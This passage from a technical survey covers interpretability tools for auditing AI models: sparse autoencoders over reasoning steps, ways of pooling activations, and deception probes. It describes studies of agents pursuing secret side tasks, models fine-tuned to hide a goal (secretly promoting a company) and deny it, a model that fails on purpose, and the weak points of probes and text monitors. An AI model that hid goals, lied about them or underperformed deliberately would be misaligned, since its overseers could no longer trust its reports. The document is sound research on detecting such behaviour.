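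This gap is larger than an auditor should expect in practice, because the rewriting removed both the usual cue words and the words that had most strongly activated the two token-level SAEs. It did not target words in the same way for the chunk-level SAEs. On the original passages, the temporal SAE had the best average recall over the five kinds of reasoning. The results also depend on how researchers combine the scores. Averaging the standard SAE's features over 128-token chunks lowered its recall of backtracking in the original passages by 31 percentage points, but raised its rejection of passages with cue words and no backtracking by 24. The test is good evidence that the selected token-level features depended on a few words, but weaker evidence of how often real passages lack those words.

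### Reasoning steps and their context

A reasoning model's written reasoning divides naturally into steps, which usually end with a line break or a full stop. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trains SAEs with only 5 to 50 features on sentence activations. A dictionary that small can't represent wording in any detail, so its features act as broad categories of reasoning.

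Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, got one vector per step by reading the activation at the line break between steps instead of averaging. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on these vectors, taken from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's solutions to 500 maths problems. GPT-5 labelled the steps as reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking or other. The features most active on reflection steps tended to have similar directions to one another, and so did those most active on backtracking steps.

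The researchers then averaged the directions specific to reflection and removed the average from the activation at the end of each step. This made the model check its work less often, and strengthening the direction made it check more often. In their main example, removing the direction shortened the solution without changing the answer. These directions therefore affect the model's behavior, but the researchers made the change in the last layer, where the activation directly determines the next word. Removing the direction may do little more than make the next step less likely to begin with a word such as "Wait".

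Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, try to isolate what each step adds. Their encoder, a small language model, reads the previous text $C$ followed by the step, and a sparse vector $a$ summarises the result. A second language model receives $C$ and $a$, and has to write out the step's tokens $s_1,\dots,s_L$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(s_i \mid C, a, s_{<i}) + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1.$$

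Suppose the previous text gives a price of $48 and the step halves it. The decoder already has access to the 48, so the vector only needs to encode that this number is halved. The penalty on $a$ discourages encoding anything else.

To check this, Yang and colleagues decoded vectors using the preceding text from a different problem. Other language models rated the output's independence from the original problem on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average scores were all above 4.9. This shows that little of the old context leaks through, but the ratings didn't measure whether the output still makes the same move, such as halving a number.

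The table shows how well a small classifier could predict properties of a step from different features. GSM8K has grade-school maths problems, and MATH-500 has harder ones. The simple guess is the most common answer or the average length. For the token-level features, a small trained network combines the features from all the tokens in the step.

| Property | Simple guess | Token-level SAE | Step-level, Qwen | Step-level, Llama |
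|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, GSM8K | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Correct, MATH-500 | 70.7% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Follows from earlier steps, MATH-500 | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Error in predicted length, GSM8K | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The large improvement in predicting a step's length is unsurprising, because the vector is meant to help reproduce the step. The result for predicting whether a step follows from the earlier ones is more relevant to an auditor, because it concerns a relation between two pieces of text. The step-level features helped predict correctness on the easier problems but not on the harder ones.

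In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the encoder has already read the finished step, so the results do not support their conclusion that language models partly know whether a step is correct before they write it. Using the predictions to weight the votes of 16 sampled answers raised accuracy on GSM8K only a little, from 46.2% to 46.8% for Qwen and from 16.6% to 19.4% for Llama.

A more basic limitation for an auditor is that the method describes how a newly trained pair of models encodes a step's text, whereas the other SAEs describe activations from the model under study. It can therefore help classify what the model wrote, but it can't reveal anything the model represented without writing it. The vectors are also hard to read as lists, because 16% to 29% of their entries are active at once, compared with 0.2% in the chunk-level dictionaries.

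### What averaging loses

Averaging a set of activations discards their order. Suppose a direction measures how strongly the model represents that it is misreporting a result. Readings of 0, 0, 1 and 1 over a turn suggest that the model began to represent the misreporting late, and readings of 1, 1, 0 and 0 suggest that it did so from the start, but both average to 0.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied partly on such timing when they concluded that Opus 4.6 had not planned to misreport a tool's result, and a turn average would have removed that evidence. The average still keeps some information about word order, because each activation already reflects the words before it.

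Averaging over a turn can also hide brief events. Suppose the deception direction has a reading of 5 at each of ten neighbouring tokens and 0 elsewhere in a turn of 1,000 tokens. The turn's mean is then 0.05. Suppose each token's reading also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and differences in topic and style add variation between turns with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of a mean over $n$ tokens is then $\sqrt{1/n + 0.01}$. The table shows the signal divided by this standard deviation, both for the ten-token passage and for a faint tone that adds 0.3 at every token.

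| Tokens averaged | Deceptive passage of ten tokens | Faint tone throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 15.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

Averaged over the full turn, the deceptive passage is only half a standard deviation above normal, so it would be lost among ordinary turns. A turn-averaged SAE is even less likely to show it, because the SAE keeps only about 128 features and this one has a value of just 0.05. Chunks of the same length as the passage work best, provided their boundaries line up with it. If a boundary between two 100-token chunks splits the passage in half, the signal in each chunk drops from 3.5 to 1.8. The faint tone, by contrast, becomes clearer as the average gets longer.

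Real activations show a similar loss. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored each token by how far its activation points in a concept's direction, then used either the average or the highest score to decide whether the text contained the concept. Averaging these scores is equivalent to scoring the average activation, so the comparison directly measures how much averaging activations hurts detection. On three text datasets, the average score gave F1 scores of 0.51, 0.52 and 0.28, while the highest gave 0.64, 0.70 and 0.45 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also uses the highest-scoring token, to keep a small harmful passage from being diluted in a long context.

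Widely spread concepts survive averaging. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to avoid a concept, then uses a probe to detect that concept from the average over all positions. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.919, and the forbidden concept was almost as easy to detect as one mentioned openly in the text. Part of the signal may come from the instruction itself, though, because it has to name the concept.

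Averaging activations over a passage or turn can cancel out a meaning that depends on more than one part of the text. Suppose a reply calls a bridge safe in its first paragraph (+1) and unsafe in its last (−1). If both readings lie along the same direction, they average to zero, the same result as for a reply that never mentions safety. If they lie along different directions, both can survive in the mean, but the dictionary can reconstruct it with one feature for each reading, so the loss doesn't require a feature that represents the contradiction. A mismatch between a user's document and the assistant's reply is also hard to capture because the two texts are in separate turns, which are averaged separately.

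Such mismatches are even harder to find with Wang and colleagues' method, because the model processes each chunk without the text before it. If an auditor processes a misleading summary this way, the source it misrepresents is missing from the model's input. Running the model on the whole transcript and averaging activations from that run would include the source, but the SAE was not trained on such activations, so its features would need to be checked again.

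### Matching the unit to the question

Turn-averaged features suit questions about a whole reply, such as what its tone or persona is, or whether it flatters the user. They also help sort thousands of transcripts, since each turn produces one short list of features. If a turn looks suspicious, the auditor can use token-level features to find the passage responsible. A nested SAE is convenient for this because one dictionary covers both levels. But this two-stage search misses a turn whose only problem is one misleading sentence, so the auditor should also run a token-level search over all the transcripts and record each feature's highest value.

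Chunks work better for long documents and for passages that change subject partway through. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) shows that, in search models, averaging over varied content dilutes its meaning, and splitting a text where its meaning shifts improves retrieval. To look for a short deceptive passage, the auditor can use overlapping chunks of about the expected length, so that at least one contains most of it. Cross-Chunk is the better target for finding other passages on the same subject, and Mean-Chunk is better for finding a kind of reasoning however it is worded.

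Steps are the natural unit for a model's written reasoning. An auditor who wants to know what the model might do next should read the activation at the end of each step, especially if they plan to intervene. Yang and colleagues' method is more useful for checking whether a written step follows from the ones before it.

To find out when the model first represented something, the auditor needs to read the activations at single tokens, in order. None of these units is enough by itself to check whether a reply matches its source. For that, the auditor can compare the features of the two texts, or ask the model whether they agree and read the activations after the question. The second method shows what the model can work out when asked, which may differ from what it worked out while writing the reply.

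## Combining evidence over many tokens to detect deception

A deception probe can score every token of a reply, but an auditor usually needs one verdict on the whole reply. The rule for combining the scores determines which deceptive replies the probe can detect and how often it flags honest ones.

### Rules for combining scores

Last-token probes use only the score at the final token, so they depend on the model having carried evidence from earlier tokens to that position. Besides taking the mean or maximum of all the token scores, an auditor can use a moving window, which averages the scores in every run of, say, 20 neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average.

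Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token reply that contains a 20-token false claim partway through. Each token in the claim scores 0.9, and every other token scores 0.1. The table shows each rule's result for this reply, for a reply with the same 20 high scores spread 50 tokens apart, and for an honest reply with one stray score of 0.9.

| Rule | 20 high scores together | 20 high scores spread out | One stray high score |
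|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.101 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 20-token window | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The window clearly separates the first reply from the honest one, but only because the first reply's high scores are next to each other. The mean is similar for the first two replies and barely rises for either. The maximum rises for all three, and stray high scores are hard to avoid in long texts. If each honest token has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the cut-off, and the tokens are independent, a maximum rule falsely flags 63% of honest 1,000-token replies ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$). To flag only 1% of them, the auditor would need a cut-off that only one honest token in 100,000 exceeds. In real text, the scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the false alarms would bunch together and affect fewer replies.

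Attention pooling learns which tokens to count. With a learned query $q$ and a learned scoring direction $v$, the score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_t e^{q\cdot h_t}\,(v\cdot h_t)}{\sum_t e^{q\cdot h_t}}.$$

Suppose $q\cdot h_t$ is 4 higher at the 20 tokens of the false claim than elsewhere. Each then counts about 55 times as much as an ordinary token. Together they get 53% of the weight, and the reply scores 0.52. But every extra token reduces their share. In a text of 900,000 tokens, the same 20 would get 0.1% of the weight, and the score would fall back to 0.101.

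### Very long prompts

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes this problem in probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, set the cut-offs on short prompts too, and then tested the probes on very long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens and were mostly code. The table shows some of the results.

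| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum, using the attention probe's scores | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest 10-token window, with attention weights inside it | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned attention, trained on long prompts as well | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The running average in the third row gives each new score the same weight as the average so far, so a single stray token can still move it a long way. The 10-token window divides attention weight among only ten neighbouring tokens, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute a short request. Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it cost 22 times as much.

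A window helps less when the meaning builds up slowly. The researchers also tested conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns. The window probe missed 26% of these, compared with 36% for attention and 63% for the mean, and it flagged 11% of harmless conversations on similar subjects. The running average missed only 5% but flagged 75% of the harmless ones. The malicious content in these tests came from users, so the error rates are weak evidence of how well the probes would detect lies by the model. However, averaging over many tokens would dilute the signal on any subject.

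Learned attention can also fail because the probe never learns which tokens matter. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention probes were consistently worse than mean pooling at reproducing a guard model's labels. When the rarer class has few training examples, the probe has little data from which to learn which tokens to weight. Balancing the classes helped a lot, but attention probes still did much worse than mean pooling on long replies.

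### Comparing two positions

None of these rules handles the bridge example, where the reply matches the source if two signs, $a$ and $b$, agree. With mean pooling, a linear probe's score is $w(a+b)/2 + c$. The two matching cases score $c+w$ and $c-w$, and both mismatching cases score $c$. A random matching case scores higher than a random mismatching one half the time, so the AUROC is 0.5. Encoding the two signs along different directions doesn't help, because the scores of both groups remain symmetric around $c$.

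The variance of the two numbers does separate them:

$$\frac{a^2+b^2}{2}-\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2=\frac{1-ab}{2}.$$

It is 0 when the signs agree and 1 when they differ. A covariance matrix extends this to many directions by recording how strongly each pair varies together over the tokens.

Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* proposes features of this kind for models of DNA, where it is common to average activations over thousands of positions. Its example is easy to adapt to text. Suppose one direction is active while the assistant speaks and another is active at a false statement. In one transcript the assistant makes the false statement, and in another the user does. Each direction has the same average in both transcripts, but the product of the two, averaged over tokens, is above zero only when the assistant makes the false statement. On one genomic task, the new features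 explained 53% more variance than mean pooling, though Goodfire calls these experiments small-scale.

Goodfire's formula, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t h_t^\top$, leaves out one step that the bridge example needs. It does not subtract the mean, and without that step the result is the same whether $a$ and $b$ agree or not, since $a^2$ and $b^2$ are always 1. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, adapted the method to deception and do subtract it:

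$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (g_t-\bar g)(g_t-\bar g)^\top,$$

where $g_t$ is a compressed version of the activation at token $t$ and $\bar g$ is its mean.

Even then, the signal weakens quickly as the text gets longer. If the two signs are accompanied by 18 tokens with value zero, the variance is 0.09 when the signs agree and 0.10 when they don't. With 998 zero tokens, the difference is 0.2% of the variance. Covariance features are good at detecting things that occur together at the same token. They are in principle better than the mean for comparing two distant sentences, but probably not much better in practice.

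A small transformer that takes activations as input can compare positions directly, as the model's own attention and MLPs can. However, this makes the probe larger, and it needs more training data.

### What earlier deception probes found

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) justifies pooling activations across tokens by noting that an activation holds the earlier context only in compressed and filtered form. Whether an auditor needs the lost information depends on the text. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. They probed only the final position because combining tokens made their probes worse, and the best final-position probe still exceeded 90% accuracy.

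*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. In detecting high-stakes conversations, the three probes that used every token reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77 on new data, while the two last-token probes reached 0.69. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, a last-token probe was best at 0.88 and mean pooling was worst. The sycophancy replies followed a template such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", so the evidence was almost entirely in the final word. In one such reply, the attention probe put 38% of its weight on that word.

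Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on one deception test set, which has only 54 examples and pairs identical replies that are honest or deceptive depending on the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before the conversation). On a larger set, where the honest and deceptive replies differ in wording, the best probe used mean pooling and reached only 0.71. The researchers chose the layer with a mean-pooled probe, which slightly favours mean pooling. But the reversal on sycophancy is too large for the choice of layer to explain and has an obvious cause in the data, so no pooling rule is best for every behaviour.

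A much larger sweep, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to show that pooling hardly matters. It trained 2,000 linear probes on Gemma 2 9B to tell whether the model was stating a fact under an honest or a dishonest system prompt. It varied the pair of prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens to average, then measured how much of the variation in performance each choice explained.

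| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens to average | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The choice of prompts matters because deception takes many forms. With the standard prompt pair, the average AUROC over ten test sets was 0.689. On one set, where models deny known facts under pressure, it was 0.374, worse than guessing. Prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised that to 0.697. Using the best prompt pair for each test set gave an average of 0.797, but the researchers picked those pairs after seeing the results, so an auditor should expect a lower average.

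The last row of the table supports only limited conclusions. The researchers always averaged the activations, using the first five tokens of the reply, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, or only the formatting tokens that mark turns. They never tried a maximum, a window or learned attention. The shares also depend on how widely they varied each choice. The row does suggest that a dishonest system prompt leaves a similar trace on most of the reply, which makes it a repeated meaning. That may not hold for a model that lies in one sentence of an otherwise honest reply.

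### The FIBS dataset

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), large enough for more complex probes. It contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts are labelled as containing a knowing falsehood, which means that the assistant's final response asserts something the model believes to be false. Statements that are misleading but true do not count.

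The hard part is establishing what a model believes. The researchers accept any one of three kinds of evidence:

- The context clearly supports the belief, for example through a tool's result.
- The context puts pressure on the model to deny something, and the model affirms it once they remove the pressure.
- The model did well on training data that it could not have learned without the belief.

A falsehood is contextual if the transcript alone is enough to label it, and introspective otherwise. FIBS consists of contextual falsehoods and false statements about well-known facts, so the same labels work for every model.

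About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. Only the final reply determines the label, so a model that lies and then admits it counts as truthful. A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting an earlier lie. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Only 5.5% of the transcripts include reasoning, which is a weakness for current use.

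They trained four kinds of probe. All of them use the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth.

| Probe | Tokens | How it uses the layers | Parameters (Qwen3.5-397B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | last one | one probe per layer, then an average | 24,582 |
| MLP | last one | one probe per layer, then an average | 6.3 million |
| Covariance | last user and assistant turns | joins the layers at each token first | 3.2 million |
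| Axial | last user and assistant turns | attends across tokens, then across layers | 7.3 million |

The covariance probe compresses each token's six activations to 64 numbers and classifies the text from the mean and covariance of these numbers across tokens, so shuffling the tokens' activations would not change its score. The axial probe is a transformer with four blocks. Each block first combines information from earlier tokens into each token, then combines information across the layers at each token.

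### Agents with a hidden task

The main tests use two collections of simulated work for AI agents, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some episodes the agent has only the user's task, while in others its system prompt adds a secret second task. A language model labelled the first step that served the secret task. The probes had to distinguish that step and all later ones from earlier steps and from honest episodes.

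After each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the probe with "No" supplied as the answer and again with "Yes", and used the difference between the two outputs as the score. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) had already found that adding a task-specific prompt before reading activations makes probes more accurate.

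So in these tests the covariance and axial probes read only the added question and its one-word answer, not the agent's work. To process that answer, the model has to combine what the user asked with what it did, perhaps over dozens of steps. Adding the question therefore makes the model do most of the combining, and the probe only has to pool a short span.

The best AUROC on SHADE-Arena was 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions as text. On BashArena, the covariance probe reached 98.0% on Qwen3.5-397B, compared with 97.6% for the strongest text monitor. Small gaps in AUROC can accompany large gaps at usable cut-offs, because AUROC averages over all cut-offs, including ones with far too many false alarms to be useful. With 1% of harmless steps flagged, the covariance probe caught 73% of the later steps on BashArena, compared with 35% for Claude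 Haiku 5.5, the text monitor with the highest AUROC.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per step is also high for long episodes. Honest BashArena episodes by this agent averaged 78 steps. An auditor who stopped an episode after any single flag would be applying the maximum rule to steps instead of tokens. If the errors were independent, that auditor would stop $1-0.99^{78}$, or 54%, of honest episodes.

The comparison with text monitors has another weakness. The secret task was written in the agent's system prompt, which the agent could attend to while processing the question, but the text monitors never saw that prompt. The probes did more than detect the prompt, because steps before the secret task began counted as harmless. But these tests don't show how well the probes would work on an agent that came up with its own hidden aim and so had no such text to attend to.

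### One token against a span

On SHADE-Arena, the two kinds of span probe did not consistently beat the single-token ones. The table shows the percentage of steps each probe caught at a 1% false alarm rate, for four of the nine agents.

| Agent | Linear | MLP | Covariance | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7 | 23.2 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 38.6 |
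| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 29.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4 | 30.5 | 64.5 | 61.2 |

The linear probe caught the most on Nemotron-3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. On Kimi K3, which is about five times as large, both span probes caught at least twice as much as either single-token probe. The span probes also did better on BashArena for Kimi K3, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 compared with 0.73 to 0.85 for the others, whichever follow-up question the researchers used.

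The researchers chose all training settings on Qwen3.5-397B, which explains part of the MLP probe's trouble on Kimi K3. Those settings gave the MLP probe an AUROC of 0.917 on held-out FIBS data for Kimi K3, while the best settings for that model gave 0.946. Tuning does not explain the linear probe's trouble, since its settings were already the best of those they tried.

Two further tests use falsehoods that the transcript alone can't reveal. In the first, the researchers kept exam questions that a model answered the same way in all ten attempts, then added a note saying that the answer key gave a different letter. When the model went along with the note without mentioning it, they asked whether it would have answered the same without the key, and supplied the false answer "Yes". The span probes consistently did better than the single-token probes. With a cut-off fixed on FIBS data and the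 model's reasoning removed, the axial probe detected 53% to 97% of the lies on all but the two weakest models, with at most 7% false alarms. The single-token probes never detected more than 42%.

The second test uses politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. All four probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, but the cut-offs from FIBS carried over less well. On Kimi K3, both span probes caught every false answer with these cut-offs, while the MLP probe caught 43% and the linear probe 17%. AUROC alone would not have shown this difference. The test is easier than real use because the researchers kept only answers that a judge rated as clearly true or clearly false and dropped the rest, which was over 80% of all answers.

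### The same denial, true and false

One test uses eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. The same denial can be a lie from one version and true from another, so a monitor that reads only the visible text can't tell the lie from the honest denial. With the reasoning removed, the axial probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials.

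Since the two sets come from different networks, some unrelated effect of the fine-tuning could contribute. A second comparison uses a single network, which secretly promotes a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but only when a line in the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. The probe scored its denials to enterprise customers higher than its honest answers about other goals almost without exception (AUROC 0.997). When the line said "free" instead, the same denial was true, and the AUROC fell to 0.745. This is still above chance, so the probe picks up something besides lying, perhaps the subject of the question. However, at the cut-off that caught 94% of the lies, the probe flagged only 2% of the true denials.

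Reading a span of tokens made almost no difference here. The median AUROC over the eight versions was 0.91 for the axial probe, 0.90 for the covariance and linear probes, and 0.89 for the MLP probe. Using the model's relative probability of "Yes" and "No" after the follow-up question, without a probe, also gave 0.91.

All four probes did poorly on a version of the model trained to fail maths questions on purpose, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.64. The axial probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model failing on purpose. The researchers take this as a sign that the model does not necessarily represent the goal when someone only asks about it. If so, no pooling rule could have detected the goal from the model's denial alone.

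In another comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues left out the follow-up question and applied the probes directly to the denials in seven of the eight versions. The axial probe's median was 0.94, while linear probes at the last token reached 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. A gap appears without the follow-up question, as one would expect if that question prompts the model to combine information from across its answer. But each linear probe used only one layer in this comparison, and the model's reasoning, which states the hidden goal, was still included.

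### What the comparison cannot separate

None of the FIBS results isolates the effect of reading more tokens, because the span probes also handle layers differently. They combine the six layers before classifying, whereas the single-token probes classify each layer separately and average the results. If a lie shows up as a difference between an early and a late layer at the last token, only the span probes can use it, even though the signal is in a single token. The axial probe is also far more flexible than the linear one. Size alone does not explain the results, because the covariance probe often beats the MLP probe despite having half as many parameters.

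Word order probably matters little in these tests. The covariance probe ignores it and does about as well as the axial probe, which doesn't.

Researchers could settle much of this by training two copies of the existing axial probe, one on the six layers of the last token only and the other on the full span, with everything else the same. Any gap in performance between them would come from the extra tokens. Running both copies on the agent's own words, with no question added, would show how much information about deception is spread across the text and how much the model gathers only when asked a question.

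## Checking that a reading follows meaning and not wording

Ordinary examples rarely reveal whether a "backtracking" feature only detects the word "wait", because people often write "wait" when they change their plans. The auditor needs texts in which the word and the meaning come apart. Wang and colleagues give one for each case, and two more complete the set:

| | With "wait" | Without "wait" |
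|---|---|---|
| Change of plan | "Wait, that road is closed; let's try another" | "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" |
| No change of plan | "Please wait by the entrance" | "Please stand by the entrance" |

A backtracking feature should be active only in the top row, and a feature for the word only in the left column. An auditor who tests just the top left and bottom right cells will give both features a perfect score. Comparing reasoning texts with ordinary ones comes close to testing only those two cells.

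### Six checks on wording

The auditor should choose the feature and its cut-off before running any checks, because a cut-off chosen afterwards can make a bad reading pass. The pass marks below are suggestions, not an established standard. They assume a cut-off that flags at most 5% of unrelated texts.

| Check | Purpose | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase with no shared content words | Does the reading survive new wording? | Flags at least 80% of paraphrases of flagged texts, and at most 10% of paraphrases of other texts |
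| Remove cue words, keep the meaning | Does the reading need those words? | Detection falls by less than 20 percentage points |
| Insert cue words into unrelated texts | Are the words enough? | Still flags at most 5% |
| Shuffle words or sentences | Does order matter? | A relation disappears; a topic remains |
| Match the lengths of both groups | Does the reading track length? | The groups stay about as far apart |
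| Put the same words in another context | Does the reading follow the context? | Changes in at least 80% of pairs where the meaning changes |

A feature that is active almost everywhere will also be active on paraphrases, so the paraphrase check needs a baseline. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) subtracts the rate at which the feature is active on paraphrases of a different text. If a feature stays active on 80% of true paraphrases and 70% of mismatched ones, the 10-point difference is the evidence that it follows the meaning.

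The auditor should also score cue removal and cue insertion separately. Wang and colleagues average the share of cue-free reasoning passages a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages it rejects. A feature that is never active detects none and rejects all, so it scores 50%. Their standard token-level SAE (46.6%) and temporal SAE (25.9%) both scored lower. The average alone would not have shown that their Mean-Chunk SAE still found most backtracking passages that lacked cue words. The auditor should take the cue words from each feature's strongest activations, since a list of obvious words may miss some that activate the feature.

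Another test also uses paired texts, but removes the meaning and keeps most of the wording. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite texts to remove one concept while changing as little else as possible. In one pair, a report of a man shot dead by police becomes a report of a man injured by police. A feature that differs between the two versions depends on something in the edit, but that could still be the word "shot". Such pairs therefore work well for finding candidate features, though they are weak evidence that a feature follows the meaning.

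The expected effect of shuffling depends on the claim. Backtracking requires a plan, then an obstacle, then a new plan, so a reading of it should weaken when the sentences are in random order, while a reading of the topic should not. Shuffling words also makes strange text, which the model may process badly, so the auditor should confirm that a topic feature survives the same shuffle.

Length matters most when the auditor uses the highest score in a text, because that score tends to rise with length. Length was also the hidden difference between chosen and rejected replies in the harmlessness data that Bhalla and colleagues examined.

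For the last check, *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) puts an ambiguous word in two contexts and swaps activations between them. After swaps in the late layers of a Llama model, over 95% of the top ten predicted tokens matched those for the other context. Activations so close to the output largely determine the next word, so swaps in earlier layers are better evidence of how the model interprets the ambiguous word.

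Small samples can make the results of any of these checks look better than they are. A feature that passes on all 20 test texts could still fail on about 14% of similar texts.

### Testing features for reasoning

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (January 2026) applies several of these checks on a large scale. The researchers first selected candidate reasoning features by the usual method. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each of 1,000 passages of written reasoning and 1,000 passages of general web text, all up to 64 tokens long. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and kept the top 100. They did this for seven model-layer combinations and two reasoning datasets. The average $d$ of the selected features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, usually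 considered a medium to large difference.

Next they took a few of the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted them into ordinary text as cue words. The simplest method put three tokens before a 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of inserting tokens or short phrases and counted the one with the largest effect. Depending on the setup, 45% to 90% of the features became noticeably more active ($d$ of at least 0.2).

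That threshold is low, and a true reasoning feature might also respond slightly to "wait". At 0.8, the threshold for a large effect, 23% to 66% of the features passed. In two older Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% of the features passed the low threshold, most of them weakly. The study has no control with random inserted tokens, and an auditor should add one. In the setup where the fewest features responded, inserting tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. However, the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so a few very active features account for much of the average.

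The researchers then took up to 20 of the remaining features from each setup, 248 in total, and had Gemini 3 Pro try to break them. It guessed what pattern a feature responds to and wrote two kinds of text:

- text without reasoning that fits the pattern, which counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning text
- paraphrases of reasoning passages, which counted against the feature if they produced less than 5% of that activation

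Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five texts of each kind per round, and stopped once it had three successes of each kind. It then judged each feature on all the evidence. None of the 248 features passed, nor did any of another 117 from three other models. One feature was active on passages in which a model plans its answer, but also on a description of somebody stocking a break room with coffee that used words such as "first", "effectively" and "thoroughly".

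The result of zero out of 248 is less decisive than it seems, because with 50 attempts of each kind, a feature that is wrong on only 10% of the texts would produce three or more errors of a given kind 89% of the time. But the search was usually much shorter in practice. Where the researchers report the number of rounds, 75% of features needed at most two, so many of them probably fail often on texts designed to fool them.

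The paraphrases are a bigger problem. One of them states that healthcare benefits from machine learning and lists some applications. That doesn't seem to involve any reasoning, so the feature's not activating may have been correct. The texts that wrongly activate features are therefore stronger evidence than the paraphrases that don't activate them.

The results also depend on how the researchers selected the features. Reasoning text and web text differ in many ways besides reasoning, and taking the highest activation favours features that respond strongly to one token. For the same model and layer, the two reasoning datasets shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features. The study shows convincingly that this selection method mostly finds features that respond to wording, but not that the dictionaries contain no reasoning features. The researchers leave open the possibility that reasoning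 is spread over many features.

### Why sparsity favours the cue

The study also includes a theoretical argument for why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the reasoning. Suppose the activation during reasoning is

$$h = a v_1 + b g.$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue such as "wait" and is the same every time. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. It is random, spread evenly over $m$ other directions, and has an average squared length of 1. Even if the SAE's dictionary contains exactly these directions, a sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks every weight by $\lambda/2$ and sets smaller ones to zero. The cue keeps a weight of $a - \lambda/2$. Each of the other weights has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{m}$, so when $m$ is large, nearly all of them disappear. The expected squared length that survives is at most

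$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}.$$

For example, if $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps 64% of its squared length. The varying part keeps about 50% if spread over 4 directions, but only about 1% if spread over 100. The researchers prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the largest weights.

The argument assumes that different pieces of reasoning share no direction except the cue's. If every change of plan moved the activation in one common direction, that direction would be as stable as the cue, and the SAE could keep it just as easily. So the theorem explains how an SAE would lose a meaning that the model represents differently each time, but it doesn't establish whether models represent reasoning that way.

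### Changing one position, each position and all positions

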